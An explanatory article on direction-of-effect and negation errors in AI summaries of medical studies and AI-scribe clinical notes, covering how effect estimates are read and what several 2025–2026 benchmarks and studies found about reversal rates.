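# Sign and direction-of-effect errors in AI summaries of quantitative documents

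## What does it mean for a summary to get the direction wrong?

A summary makes a direction error when it reverses a finding. It may describe a drug that lowered the risk of relapse as raising it, a loss that narrowed as widening, or a symptom that the patient denied as present. The figures around the claim may all be right. People make these errors too, but researchers have studied them specifically since AI systems began to summarize research papers, clinical notes and financial reports in bulk.

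The summaries are written by language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. To summarize a document, a model writes a shorter version piece by piece, mostly in new wording. The document is called the source, and a summary is faithful if it agrees with the source. A faithful summary can still be false, because it repeats any mistakes in the source. It also repeats spin, which is when a study's authors make a result look more favorable than the data support.

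Researchers call unfaithful content hallucination. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) distinguishes intrinsic hallucination, which misrepresents material in the source, from extrinsic hallucination, which adds material that is not in the source. Reversed findings are intrinsic. In an example from *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), the source reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary states that the regulator rejected it. The agency, disease and year are correct, and only the verb is reversed.

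### Reversals, null errors and milder faults

The direction of effect is whether a reported quantity went up, went down or showed no clear difference, relative to a stated comparison. A reversal is a summary statement whose direction is the opposite of the source's. The term also covers polarity, meaning whether a statement affirms or denies something, so writing "chest pain" for "no chest pain" is a reversal even though nothing rose or fell. A null error is a summary statement that reports an effect where the source found no clear difference, or no clear difference where the source found an effect. The source and the summary can each report any of the three directions, which gives nine possible cases.

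| Source | Summary: up | Summary: down | Summary: no clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Agrees | Reversal | Null error |
| Down | Reversal | Agrees | Null error |
| No clear difference | Null error | Null error | Agrees |

Null errors fill four cells and reversals fill two, so a model that picked wrong cells at random would make twice as many null errors as reversals. A single "direction error rate" that pools the two could consist mostly of null errors, which are milder.

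Published categories do group reversed effects with errors about null findings. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 conclusions that AI agents wrote on medical questions with systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the trials on a question. It lists "Incorrect Direction-of-Effect" as a failure mode that includes both reversed effects and null findings presented as benefits or harms. In its printed example, which is a null error, an agent wrote that large trials had found no statistically significant improvement from early open surgery for brain hemorrhage, while the review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and may reduce deaths. However, the agent had searched the open web and was describing particular trials of one kind of surgery, so it may have been faithful to what it had read while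 disagreeing with the review.

Other errors leave the direction unchanged. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted errors in scientific manuscripts to test whether AI reviewers would catch them, and sorted the errors by type. Changing a 2.25-fold speed-up to 2.5-fold is an error of magnitude, while a reversed trend has its own category. The categories can still overlap. The study classes a change from "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods" as an exaggerated claim, but it is also a null error by the definitions above.

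Omission is a different error, since a finding that the summary leaves out has no cell in the table. Overgeneralization is also different. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, define it as a conclusion broader than the one in the original text. They look for three signs of it: a claim about some patients becomes a claim about patients in general, the past tense becomes the present, or a description becomes a recommendation. For example, "The drug reduced relapse among the trial's participants" becomes "the drug reduces relapse". The new sentence may mislead, but it gives the same direction of effect.

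Reversals should be counted separately from other errors because they can flip a reader's decision. *RWESummary* (Mukerji, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models summarize studies of patient records, scores direction separately from numerical accuracy and completeness. Its example of a combined score gives direction the most weight, on the reasoning that reporting a protective drug as harmful is worse than getting a figure wrong or omitting an outcome. A decision flip occurs when, for example, a doctor would have prescribed the drug after reading the source but decides against it after reading the summary.

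### How to read an effect estimate

Studies that compare two groups usually summarize the comparison as one number, the effect estimate. The estimate is either a difference, which subtracts one group's result from the other's, or a ratio, which divides one by the other. A difference of 0 or a ratio of 1 means the groups had the same result. The odds ratio, common in medicine, divides the odds of an event in one group by the odds in the other. The odds are the number of people who had the event divided by the number who did not.

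Ratios below 1 all fall between 0 and 1, while ratios above 1 have no upper limit. Statisticians therefore take logarithms. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, point out that a halving (0.5) and a doubling (2) are opposites, yet their average is 1.25. Their natural logs are −0.69 and 0.69, which average to 0, the log of 1. On the log scale, a ratio is negative for less and positive for more.

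An estimate comes with a confidence interval, which shows how precise the estimate is. Strictly, according to the textbook chapter *Fundamental Statistics*, if researchers repeated the study endlessly, 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true effect, provided the assumptions behind them hold. When the interval includes the no-difference value, the result is by convention not statistically significant, and its p-value is usually above 0.05.

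For example, one of the inputs that Mukerji and colleagues print compares two classes of diabetes drug in people with lung disease. For hospital visits because of flare-ups of bronchiectasis, a chronic airway disease, the odds ratio was 0.4, with an interval from 0.155 to 1.03. For visits because of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, it was 0.969, with an interval from 0.889 to 1.06. Neither result is significant, but the second interval stays close to 1, while the first is compatible with anything from a cut in the odds of roughly 85% to a slight rise. A summary could accurately report "no clear difference" for both, but "no difference" would badly misdescribe the first.

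*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) warns against treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect. It describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the confidence interval allowed for a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. The editorial *There was no difference (p = 0.079)* calls its own title a contradiction in terms, because a sample with no difference at all would have given a p-value of 1.

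Scientists often describe non-significant results as showing no effect. Of the 278 non-significant results that *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* examined in abstracts, 63% were worded as evidence of no effect and only 26% as a lack of significant difference. A model that copies "no effect" from such an abstract is faithful to it, but changing "no significant difference" to "no effect" distorts the claim by making it stronger, even though the summary stays in the bottom right cell of the table.

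### The verdict is a product of three signs

Readers seldom want the sign of the estimate for its own sake. They want to know whether the treatment helped. Higgins and colleagues note that a value above or below the no-difference point can mean either benefit or harm, depending on which group comes first in the comparison and on the nature of the outcome. That amounts to a small piece of arithmetic:

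verdict = sign of the estimate × order of comparison × outcome valence

Three signs together determine whether a drug helped. The estimate's sign is positive if the estimate is above the no-difference value and negative if it is below. The comparison's sign is positive for drug versus placebo and negative for placebo versus drug. The outcome's sign is positive if more of the outcome is good, as with survival or revenue, and negative if more of it is bad, as with deaths or costs. If the product of the three signs is positive, the drug helped.

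For example, a trial might compare a drug with placebo and find an odds ratio of 0.80 for relapse, with the whole confidence interval below 1. The log of 0.80 is about −0.22, so the estimate is negative. The order of comparison counts as positive because the drug comes first, and the outcome counts as negative because relapse is bad. Multiplying the three signs gives a positive, which means the drug helped. The table below shows this result in its top row and altered versions beneath it.

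| Statement | Estimate | Order | Valence | The drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug vs. placebo, relapse, 0.80 (source) | − | + | − | helped |
| Drug vs. placebo, relapse, 1.25 | + | + | − | harmed |
| Placebo vs. drug, relapse, 0.80 | − | − | − | harmed |
| Drug vs. placebo, staying well, 0.80 | − | + | + | harmed |
| Placebo vs. drug, relapse, 1.25 | + | − | − | helped |
| Drug vs. placebo, staying well, 1.25 | + | + | + | helped |
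| Placebo vs. drug, staying well, 0.80 | − | − | + | helped |

Each of the three "harmed" rows flips one sign, which reverses the verdict. The last three rows flip two, which restores it, and all three accurately restate the source, because 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.80. Flipping all three signs would reverse the verdict again. The figure 0.80 appears in four rows, two where the drug helps and two where it harms, so checking that a summary kept the number doesn't show whether it got the direction right. Checking only the verb can lead to rejecting a correct summary. "Placebo raised the odds of relapse" is true, even though the source says "lowered". Any test of faithfulness, whether done by a person or by an automatic factual-consistency metric, has to compare the product of all three signs.

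When the source reports no clear difference, the first factor is effectively zero, so the product is zero whatever the other factors are. There is no verdict to reverse, so null errors need their own category.

Switching the outcome from relapse to staying well inverts an odds ratio, so 0.80 becomes 1.25. This doesn't work for risk ratios, which compare the share of people who had the event. If 40% of the placebo group relapse, an odds ratio of 0.80 means that about 35% of the drug group do. The risk ratio is then 0.87 for relapse and 1.09 for staying well, whereas inverting 0.87 would give 1.15, which has the right direction but the wrong size. The drug prevented about 13% of relapses, not the 20% a reader would infer by mistaking the odds ratio for a risk ratio. That misreading is an error of magnitude, and Higgins and colleagues call it quite common.

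### Where a sign can be lost

The simplest way to reverse a claim is to drop or add a negation word. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a test of software that converts documents into text, lists among its critical errors the loss of a "not", "no" or "never", or the addition of a "not" after a verb such as "is". In a small pilot on transcripts of medical lectures, *AI_LectureNote* (2026) tracked 101 passages containing a polarity cue. It counted missing cues together with wrong ones, because processing had introduced omissions that a count of wrong cues alone would have missed. Polarity errors were rarer than other changes in meaning but mattered more clinically. Omitting a "no" is more serious than most omissions because it makes the statement false.

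A summary can also get the direction wrong by swapping antonyms, such as "increased" and "decreased", "approved" and "rejected", or "widened" and "narrowed". The two words in each pair fit the same place in a sentence and appear in the same kinds of document.

A summary can swap the comparison groups. The swap tends to look odd when one group took a placebo, since few readers expect a placebo to do better, but either order sounds reasonable when both groups took real drugs, as in the diabetes example. The sign of a change over time also depends on the order of subtraction. Higgins and colleagues mention that researchers compute change from baseline either by subtracting the later measurement from the earlier one or the other way round, so a 5-point drop in symptoms may be reported as 5 or as −5.

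Scales are easy to misread because a high score is good on some and bad on others. Before pooling depression scales that run in opposite directions, reviewers have to multiply one set of means by −1, and the handbook chapter by Higgins and colleagues requires them to report the reversal. Conventions vary between papers. *Effects of El Niño and the Positive Indian Ocean Dipole*, a review of climate and welfare, switches signs so that a positive number for disease incidence means less disease and a positive number for prices means lower prices. In *The Association Between the Nursing Work Environment and Missed Nursing Care*, negative values are favorable. Each paper explains its choice in the methods section. A model that works from a results table without that explanation, or gives it too little weight, will report a fall as a rise even if it copies every digit correctly. Company accounts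 also have sign conventions, such as brackets around a negative figure.

Dropping either half of a double negative reverses its meaning. "Patients did not fail to respond" means that they responded, but "did not respond" and "failed to respond" both mean the opposite. Null results can also lead a model to report a direction, because the estimate nearly always falls on one side of no effect. The odds ratio of 0.4 above looks like a large benefit to anyone who ignores the interval.

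### Why fluent text hides the error

A direction error is hard to notice because the wrong sentence reads as well as the correct one. If a drug reduced relapse, "the drug increased relapse" is still grammatical and on topic, and it can appear beside the right odds ratio. Many other mistakes are easier to spot. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), one of the errors the specialists noted was "inhalation of 100%" with the word for oxygen left out. A reader would notice that gap and go back to the source. The specialists associated missing words, grammatical errors and choppy flow with human authors, and "lack of mistakes" with the summaries they suspected were AI-written.

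A summary that gets the direction wrong states the opposite of its source without any sign that the two disagree. In a parallel case from medical advice, The Guardian (2026) reported that Google's AI summaries had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts described as the exact opposite of what patients should hear. Advice to eat less fat sounds so ordinary that a patient would have little reason to question it.

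First-hand knowledge may not protect people from a misleading summary either. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), researchers at Georgetown and elsewhere found that misleading AI summaries of a video cut eyewitness accuracy from 84% to 45%. A video is very different from a trial report, but most readers of a summary have not seen the source, so they have even less to check it against.

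### Frequent errors and systematic errors

An error rate shows how often a model reverses findings, but not whether the reversals are systematic, meaning that they tend to go in the same direction. Cochrane, which publishes many of the systematic reviews in medicine, defines bias as a systematic error in results or inferences and notes that it can lead to underestimation or overestimation of a treatment's effect.

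Suppose a model summarizes 1,000 findings, 500 in favor of a treatment and 500 against, and reverses 50 of them. If it reverses 25 in each direction, 500 summaries are still favorable, although 50 of the 1,000 are wrong. If all 50 reversals turn harm into benefit, 550 summaries are favorable. The error rate is 5% in both cases.

Checking whether a model's reversals lean in one direction requires comparing the share of "up" findings that it reports as "down" with the share of "down" findings that it reports as "up". Raw counts can mislead because they also depend on how many findings of each kind there are. Suppose 900 findings are favorable and 100 are unfavorable, and the model has a 5% chance of reversing each one. On average, it will turn 45 benefits into harms and 5 harms into benefits, which looks like a strong bias against the treatment even though both kinds of finding are equally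 likely to be reversed. Null errors also need to be compared by rate. A lean toward finding effects would mean that the model reports null results as effects at a higher rate than it reports real effects as null.

Evenly spread errors also do some damage. In that last example, they reduce the number of favorable findings from 900 to 860, so the evidence looks more mixed than it is. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows the effects of both even and uneven errors in a simulation of 10,000 patient records, in which an AI annotator marks whether each patient had a bad reaction to an antibiotic. The true effect of the new drug on the log-odds scale was 1.0. An annotator that was 85% accurate, with its errors spread at random, gave an estimate of 0.62. Two other annotators were more accurate but gave estimates further from the true effect. One was 93.6% accurate but missed a quarter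 of the reactions among patients on the new drug and almost none among the rest. Its estimate was 0.37, which makes the drug look much safer than it is. The other was 93.8% accurate but missed reactions mainly in the comparison group. Its estimate was 1.43, which makes the drug look more dangerous than it is.

None of the three annotators changed the sign of the effect, but the same mechanism can reverse it in real data. Yang and Wang also had several models label Russian state television reports from an earlier study, which had found that officials were more likely to get credit for good economic news. The finding held with some models' labels but reversed with others', so that officials appeared more likely to be blamed for bad news.

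## How often do AI summaries of medical research reverse the finding?

Outright reversals appear to be a minority of the mistakes that AI systems make about medical research, but the published figures don't establish their exact share. Most evaluations count reversals together with errors about null results, exaggerated claims or wrong numbers, and several use other AI models to do the counting. The totals still give a rough sense of scale, and individual examples show how reversals happen.

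### Scoring direction on its own

Mukerji and colleagues come close to measuring direction errors separately from other errors. They work for Atropos Health, a company that runs studies of patient records for clinicians and other clients and has its own AI tool for summarizing the results. Their benchmark uses 13 of those studies. For each one, a model writes a plain-English summary from the clinical question, the study design and the results, including effect estimates, confidence intervals and p-values. Because the model doesn't have to find the results in a long paper, the benchmark tests only how it puts them into words.

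The test covered nine models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all from mid-2025 or earlier. Three language models prompted to act as judges rated each summary for direction, numerical accuracy and completeness. The models' average scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.95 for direction, 0.77 to 0.97 for numerical accuracy and 0.82 to 1.0 for completeness. Getting the direction right was therefore at least as hard as copying the numbers, even though the models were given the estimates.

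The judges checked whether the summary gave each effect as positive, negative or neutral, so null errors lower the score just as reversals do. A score of 0.72 therefore does not mean that the model reversed 28% of the findings. The printed example, on diabetes drugs and lung disease, has seven outcomes, and the confidence interval for each includes 1, so a summary of that study could contain seven null errors but no reversals.

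The averages also don't show how far the judges agreed. Three judges and 13 studies make 39 ratings per model, and the published scores are consistent with yes-or-no votes (0.72 is 28 out of 39, and 0.95 is 37 out of 39). If the judges did vote that way, the worst model received 11 "no" votes. All three judges could have rejected three summaries and two of them a fourth, or 11 summaries could have been rejected by one judge each, in which case a majority approved all 13.

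All three judges were also among the nine models tested. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored highest for both direction and numbers, so it helped grade its own winning summaries. If the scores come from yes-or-no votes, self-grading can't explain much of its score, because even if it approved all 13 of its own summaries, the other two judges must have given at least 24 approvals out of 26. A few lenient votes could still have decided the ranking, since each vote moves a score by more than two points out of 100.

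Mukerji and colleagues call the results provisional and say that people should check the jury's verdicts in future. Outsiders can run the code but not repeat the test on the same studies, because the data are proprietary. The company also has a commercial interest in the results.

### Reversals and null errors in the same test

Questions with fixed answers can separate the two kinds of error. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) turned the findings of 100 Cochrane reviews into a benchmark called MedEvidence. It has 284 questions, each comparing an outcome under one treatment with the same outcome under another. A model reads the studies behind the review, but not the review itself, and picks one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" means the reviewers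 analyzed the data but could not reach a conclusion, and "insufficient data" means they had too little to analyze.

DeepSeek V3, the best of 24 models, matched the reviews on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. These percentages fit 250 scored questions rather than 284, which would mean DeepSeek V3 got 94 wrong. Its accuracy fell to about 32% when it had to answer from memory, so it was clearly using the studies when it had them.

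Most models on the benchmark did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower", somewhat worse on "no difference" and "insufficient data", and worst on "uncertain effect". Even the better models rarely chose "uncertain effect" and often confused it with "no difference". This suggests that their main difficulty is telling one kind of inconclusive result from another, rather than telling higher from lower.

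The worked examples published with the benchmark point the same way. They include 14 wrong answers, leaving aside two that only broke the format rules:

| Review's answer | Model's answer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Higher or lower | The opposite | 2 |
| No difference | Higher or lower | 3 |
| Uncertain effect or insufficient data | Higher or lower | 2 |
| Uncertain effect or insufficient data | No difference | 4 |
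| Higher, lower or no difference | Uncertain effect | 3 |

The researchers chose these examples to illustrate different failures, so the counts do not show how often each failure occurs. The examples do show that both reversals came from errors in the comparison, not in the numbers.

One of the two questions asked whether the risk of cholera was higher or lower with the vaccine Dukoral than with placebo, and the right answer was "lower". DeepSeek V3 instead compared two doses of the vaccine with two doses plus a booster, found that people without the booster were at greater risk, and answered "higher". The other question asked whether the risk of sore throat and dry mouth was higher or lower with botulinum toxin type A than with type B. Llama 3.0 8B, a small model, correctly wrote that dry mouth was more common with type B, but then answered "higher" when the right answer for type A was "lower".

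Llama 4 Scout made a similar mistake in an answer that counts as a null error. The question compared hospital stays after two ways of reattaching the pancreas, and the review found no difference. The model relied on one study in which patients stayed 16 days after the first operation and 12 after the second. It answered "lower", which describes the second operation. The answer disagreed with the review and also reversed that study's result.

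In all three cases, the model copied the figures correctly but did not preserve the order of comparison, one of the three signs that determine the verdict.

### When a null error is a faithful summary

Null errors in MedEvidence often have a different cause. A model may report each study correctly but miss what the studies show together. In one example from Polzak and colleagues' slides about the benchmark, the question was whether more patients survive when untrained bystanders performing cardiopulmonary resuscitation give continuous chest compressions than when they pause for rescue breaths. None of the three trials found a significant difference, and the model answered "no difference". But the reviewers pooled the trials and found a risk ratio for survival of 1.21 (interval 1.01 to 1.46) in favor of continuous compressions.

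Pooling can produce a significant result from inconclusive trials because more data make an estimate more precise. Suppose the three trials were the same size and each found a ratio of 1.21. Each trial's interval would be √3 times as wide as the pooled one on the log scale, and would run from about 0.88 to 1.67. Every trial would be inconclusive by itself, although all three pointed the same way. A model that counts significant results will report no difference, which in this case hides a survival benefit.

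The opposite mistake occurs when a model accepts a study that the reviewers distrusted. One trial reported significantly less fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease who took the drug doxepin. The reviewers judged that 12 patients were too few to draw a conclusion, so the right answer was "insufficient data". DeepSeek R1 answered "lower", which summarizes the trial faithfully but is overconfident as a conclusion about doxepin.

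MedEvidence therefore measures something harder than faithful summarization. Questions based on a single study are the closest to ordinary summarization, and no model answered even 60% of these correctly. But the correct answers are still the reviewers' judgments of the study rather than the study's own claims. Every model was wrong on 53 questions, possibly because the answers depend on expertise that the studies don't supply.

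DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when every study supported the review's answer, and 41% when none did. Part of this gap comes from how Polzak and colleagues measured agreement. They had DeepSeek V3 itself answer the question from each study alone, so a question counted as having full agreement only if the model had already answered it correctly from every study.

### What a contradiction score can show

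Summaries are free text rather than multiple-choice answers, so researchers usually check them by splitting them into sentences or single claims and testing each one against the source. A common tool for this is an entailment model, which labels a statement as supported by a text, contradicted by it or neutral to it.

Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, used this method on 1,800 summaries. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarized 200 completed trials once for healthcare providers, once for patients and once for payers such as insurers. The trials were on cancer (146), mental health (34) and type 2 diabetes (20). The models received only selected fields from each trial's registry record, including its outcome results, and instructions to add nothing. The entailment model then estimated the probability that the record contradicted each sentence of a summary. A summary's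 contradiction score is the average of those probabilities.

A reversed sentence should raise the contradiction score, but so should a wrong number or the wrong group of patients. The score is also an average, so a ten-sentence summary gets 0.1 whether one sentence has a contradiction probability of 1 and the rest have 0, or all ten have 0.1. Williams also tested whether background from related research papers would help. The score changed most for GPT-4o, falling by 0.010. With ten sentences per summary, that could mean one fewer contradictory sentence in every ten summaries, or a slightly lower probability for every sentence.

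The contradiction score also may not track errors at all. One annotator rated 51 of the summaries on six scales, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The average was 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims, 2.29 for factual accuracy, 2.71 for balanced reporting and 2.73 for the handling of statistics. Summaries with higher contradiction scores tended to get better ratings for balanced reporting (95% interval for the correlation, 0.22 to 0.66), the opposite of what a useful score should show.

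Williams interprets this correlation as a sign that the score is sensitive to one-sided reporting, but its direction suggests the opposite. This may be because balanced summaries contain more sentences about side effects and null results, some of which the entailment model misclassifies as contradictions. Whatever the reason, the score can't show how often the three models reverse a finding, and it may not even identify the worse summaries. The human ratings don't provide a reversal rate either, because none of the annotator's six scales measures direction separately.

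### Contradictions in longer answers

Jung and colleagues also check texts piece by piece, but with an LLM judge instead of an entailment model. They asked AI agents 268 medical questions, each answered by a recent Cochrane review. The agents searched the web and wrote a paragraph, which the researchers' software split into single claims. The judge then marked each claim as supported, contradicted or not supported by the review. Across all the systems and settings, it marked between 3.0% and 8.4% of claims as contradicted and between 35% and 70% as not supported.

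The share of whole conclusions with at least one contradicted claim was far higher, from 44.8% to 84.0%, but this share depends heavily on how much a system writes. The results below are for five systems with unrestricted web access.

| System | Claims per conclusion | Claims contradicted | Conclusions with a contradicted claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6 | 4.3% | 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.5 | 3.6% | 60.8% |
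| o3 Deep Research | 34.2 | 3.6% | 55.2% |
| DR Tulu | 21.3 | 4.3% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.4 | 6.7% | 62.7% |

GPT-5.1 and DR Tulu, a small open research agent, contradicted the review at the same rate per claim, but GPT-5.1's conclusions were much more likely to contain a contradiction because they were two and a half times as long. If each claim independently had a 4.3% chance of contradicting the review, a text of *n* claims would contain at least one contradiction with probability 1 − 0.957ⁿ, which is about 60% for 21 claims and about 91% for 54. The observed figures are somewhat lower, probably because contradictions cluster in the same texts.

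Products that the public and doctors already use had similar rates. The judge found a contradicted claim in 56.3% of the conclusions from Google's AI Overviews and 59.0% of those from its AI Mode. For OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, the figure was 50.8%, although only 3.0% of its individual claims were contradicted. All three could have found the Cochrane review online. When the researchers blocked other systems from accessing the reviews, contradictions generally became more common. For o3 Deep Research, the share of contradicted claims rose from 3.6% to 6.3%.

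Reversals make up only part of these percentages. Doctors' labels served as the standard, and the labeling guidelines also count a claim as contradicted if it overstates the review, generalizes beyond it, or makes a null error. Jung and colleagues read 30 conclusions by hand and named wrong direction as a common failure, but they didn't report how many had it.

They also read 20 agent logs and found that 18 contained a failure in combining the evidence. Some agents turned "insufficient" or "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that a treatment works, even after retrieving the review that described the evidence as uncertain. Others reported precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. The first fault makes an inconclusive result look like a benefit, rather than turning a benefit into a harm.

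### The judge's own mistakes

The contradiction rates depend on how accurately an LLM judge labels the claims. Jung and colleagues had two doctors label 129 claims, with a third to settle disagreements, and compared several LLM judges against those labels. The best judge, GPT-5.4 mini, matched the doctors' labels on 83% of the claims used for testing.

That figure is probably slightly too favorable, because the researchers tried 60 combinations of model, prompt and settings and kept the one that did best on those same claims. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses across the three labels, was 0.84, but it fell to 0.74 or 0.73 when they changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Such a large drop from a small change suggests that luck played some part in the best result.

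In most of the reported mistakes, the judge was too strict. In one case, an agent wrote that antibiotics do not meaningfully shorten symptoms in children with respiratory or sinus infections. Both doctors considered this supported by a review of antibiotics for the common cold and similar conditions, but the judge rejected it because the review used different terms for the illness and the outcome. Errors of this kind move claims from "supported" to "not supported" and do not change the count of contradictions.

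False alarms would matter more, because contradictions are rare. If a judge wrongly flagged 2 of every 100 sound claims, those mistakes would account for about half of a measured 4% contradiction rate. The test set isn't enough to determine how often this happens in practice, because it contained only 19 contradicted claims, about 15% of the total, a much higher share than in the agents' real output.

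In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 on a combined measure of correctness and coverage, with the reviews blocked. The best system in the original test scored 0.337 under the same rule, though on different questions. Six other recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. The measure also penalizes missing and unsupported claims, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean fewer reversals.

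### How doctors do on the same tasks

Three clinicians each answered 20 MedEvidence questions as a human comparison, using the same texts as the models and taking about ten minutes per question. They averaged 72% correct, about ten percentage points above DeepSeek V3. With only 60 human answers, the true gap could be much larger or close to zero. For each question, at least one clinician answered correctly, so none was impossible, but the three often disagreed.

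The two doctors who labeled claims for Jung and colleagues also disagreed often. Working separately, they spent about six minutes on each claim and chose the same label for 69% of them. They also sometimes disagreed on a second task, checking whether an agent's text covered the review's conclusions. One claim from a review was that extra rehabilitation after a stroke "may provide" added benefits. The agent wrote, more generally, that higher doses of therapy lead to better movement. One doctor accepted this as support, partly because the review's claim was hedged, and the other did not.

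Some of the AI errors counted in the benchmarks are therefore disagreements about how strong the evidence is, and trained people disagree about that too. Whether a result went up or down is much less open to interpretation. Neither comparison reports how often the doctors mistook an increase for a decrease or the reverse, so it is unclear whether AI systems reverse medical findings more often than people do.

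## How often do AI-written clinical notes turn a yes into a no?

A reversed yes or no appears between once in every 24 AI-written clinical notes and once in every four or five, depending on how strictly reviewers count. Only a few studies count these errors separately, and they define them differently.

### Why notes depend on yes and no

Much of a clinical note records what is present and what is absent. A patient reports chest pain but no fever, a scan shows no bleeding, an allergy rules out one antibiotic, and one drug stops as another starts. Doctors use absent findings to rule out diagnoses, so "no neck stiffness" can matter as much as the headache that brought the patient in. Whoever treats the patient next usually can't check the note against the original conversation.

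A short word often decides whether a clinical note reports a finding or denies it. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* (2026), a project that labels symptoms in hospital records, gives the example "She slipped but did not fall", which mentions a fall but denies it. Other denials don't contain the word "not", such as "NAD", for "nothing abnormal discovered".

In a consultation, the doctor often names the symptom and the patient only answers yes or no. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (2026) reviews AI scribes, programs that listen to the consultation and draft the note. It warns that if a scribe confuses the speakers, it can record the doctor's question as something the patient reported. It also lists faults that can arise when the software writes the note, including recording a denied symptom as present.

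### GPT-4's notes, sentence by sentence

The largest sentence-level check is by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They tested 18 note-writing setups, mostly different ways of prompting GPT-4, on the same 25 consultations, nearly all mock primary care visits with actors as patients. This produced 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. Two doctors compared each sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

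The doctors found hallucinations in 191 sentences, or 1.47%. Of these, 82 were fabrications, 56 were negation errors, 33 mixed up unrelated topics and 20 gave a cause that nobody had mentioned. Negation errors, in which the output "negates a clinically relevant fact", appeared in 0.43% of all sentences. Notes averaged 29 sentences, so if these errors were spread evenly, about one note in eight would contain one.

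The negation errors were probably not spread evenly across setups. One setup, which first broke the transcript into a list of facts, produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, while another produced three. If negation errors made up the same share of hallucinations in both, the first setup had about 16 of them and the second had one. The 450 notes also include a set that clinicians wrote for comparison and a set that GPT-4 revised from deliberately flawed drafts, so the average doesn't describe any one product.

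The definition covers a yes that becomes a no, but it may also miss the reverse. When a patient denies a symptom and the note lists it as present, a reviewer could reasonably call that a fabrication instead.

Asgari and colleagues rated a hallucination as major if it could change the diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and 84 of the 191 hallucinations were major. At the same rate, about 25 of the 56 negation errors would be major. The true number could be higher, because Asgari and colleagues describe negation errors as the most concerning type. Most negation errors were in the plan, the part of the note that lists next steps for other clinicians, and they contradicted what the doctor and patient had said.

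All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which makes this kind of software, and the first setups used prompts from its product. The GPT-4 version they tested dates from 2023, so newer models may do better.

### Commercial scribes in 2026

In a more recent study, *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) looked for reversals in both directions in notes from three commercial scribes. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the products and collected 565 notes. An AI model then searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for any other error. Two AI reviewers from different companies checked the possible errors, with instructions to reject any that they could defensibly reject, and a third model decided when they disagreed.

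The search for reversed polarity found 167 candidates, of which 24 survived. That is one for every 24 notes and about 4% of the 618 surviving findings of all kinds.

The count depends heavily on the reviewer's instructions. When Fox and colleagues asked one reviewer to keep anything a reasonable colleague would want corrected in a fifth of the notes, the share of candidates it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Under this lenient instruction, the share was between 63% and 94% for polarity and the other error types with enough cases to measure. Applying that range to all 167 polarity candidates gives 105 to 157 errors, or roughly one for every four or five notes. The one-in-eight figure for GPT-4 falls between the strict and lenient counts.

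The strict count probably leaves out real errors. A doctor on the research team and an outside clinician judged all 13 rejected candidates they saw to be real errors. The AI reviewers had rated those 13 as important but rejected them anyway, so they don't represent all the rejected candidates. Among surviving findings of all kinds, the doctor upheld 20 of 21, and the outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

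One group of 16 findings, from four consultations, consisted of false denials of swelling or redness. In one case, the patient reported inflamed knees and the doctor's examination confirmed swelling and redness, but the note recorded that the patient denied both. Some of the 16 findings may be repeats, because different searches could flag the same error. An AI grader rated 13 of them as critical, meaning they could plausibly affect treatment or safety.

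Some reversals fall outside the polarity category. In one consultation, the doctor suggested a thumb splint, immediately took it back ("not a thumb spica") and chose a wrist brace instead. Two of the three products still recorded the splint as applied. Fox and colleagues don't consider this a negation error, although the notes affirmed what the doctor had negated. Another 32 findings involved planned tests that the notes recorded as done, such as a heart tracing that the patient still had to book. These also turn a no into a yes, so the 24 polarity findings understate the total number of reversals.

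Fox and colleagues sell tools for evaluating AI, though they used none of their products in the study.

### Allergies

A clinical note can wrongly record an allergy or wrongly rule one out. In one of Fox and colleagues' consultations, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to the question about allergies, and a scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so the entry could lead a doctor to withhold it. This error is an invention rather than a reversal, because the recording doesn't contain a clear answer.

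Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) report a true reversal in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*. Their scribe, working from video of simulated interviews about patients' medicines, recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known". It got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong (about 2%), including the allergy and nine dates of birth. A total error rate gives each of these errors equal weight.

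### Summaries of hospital records

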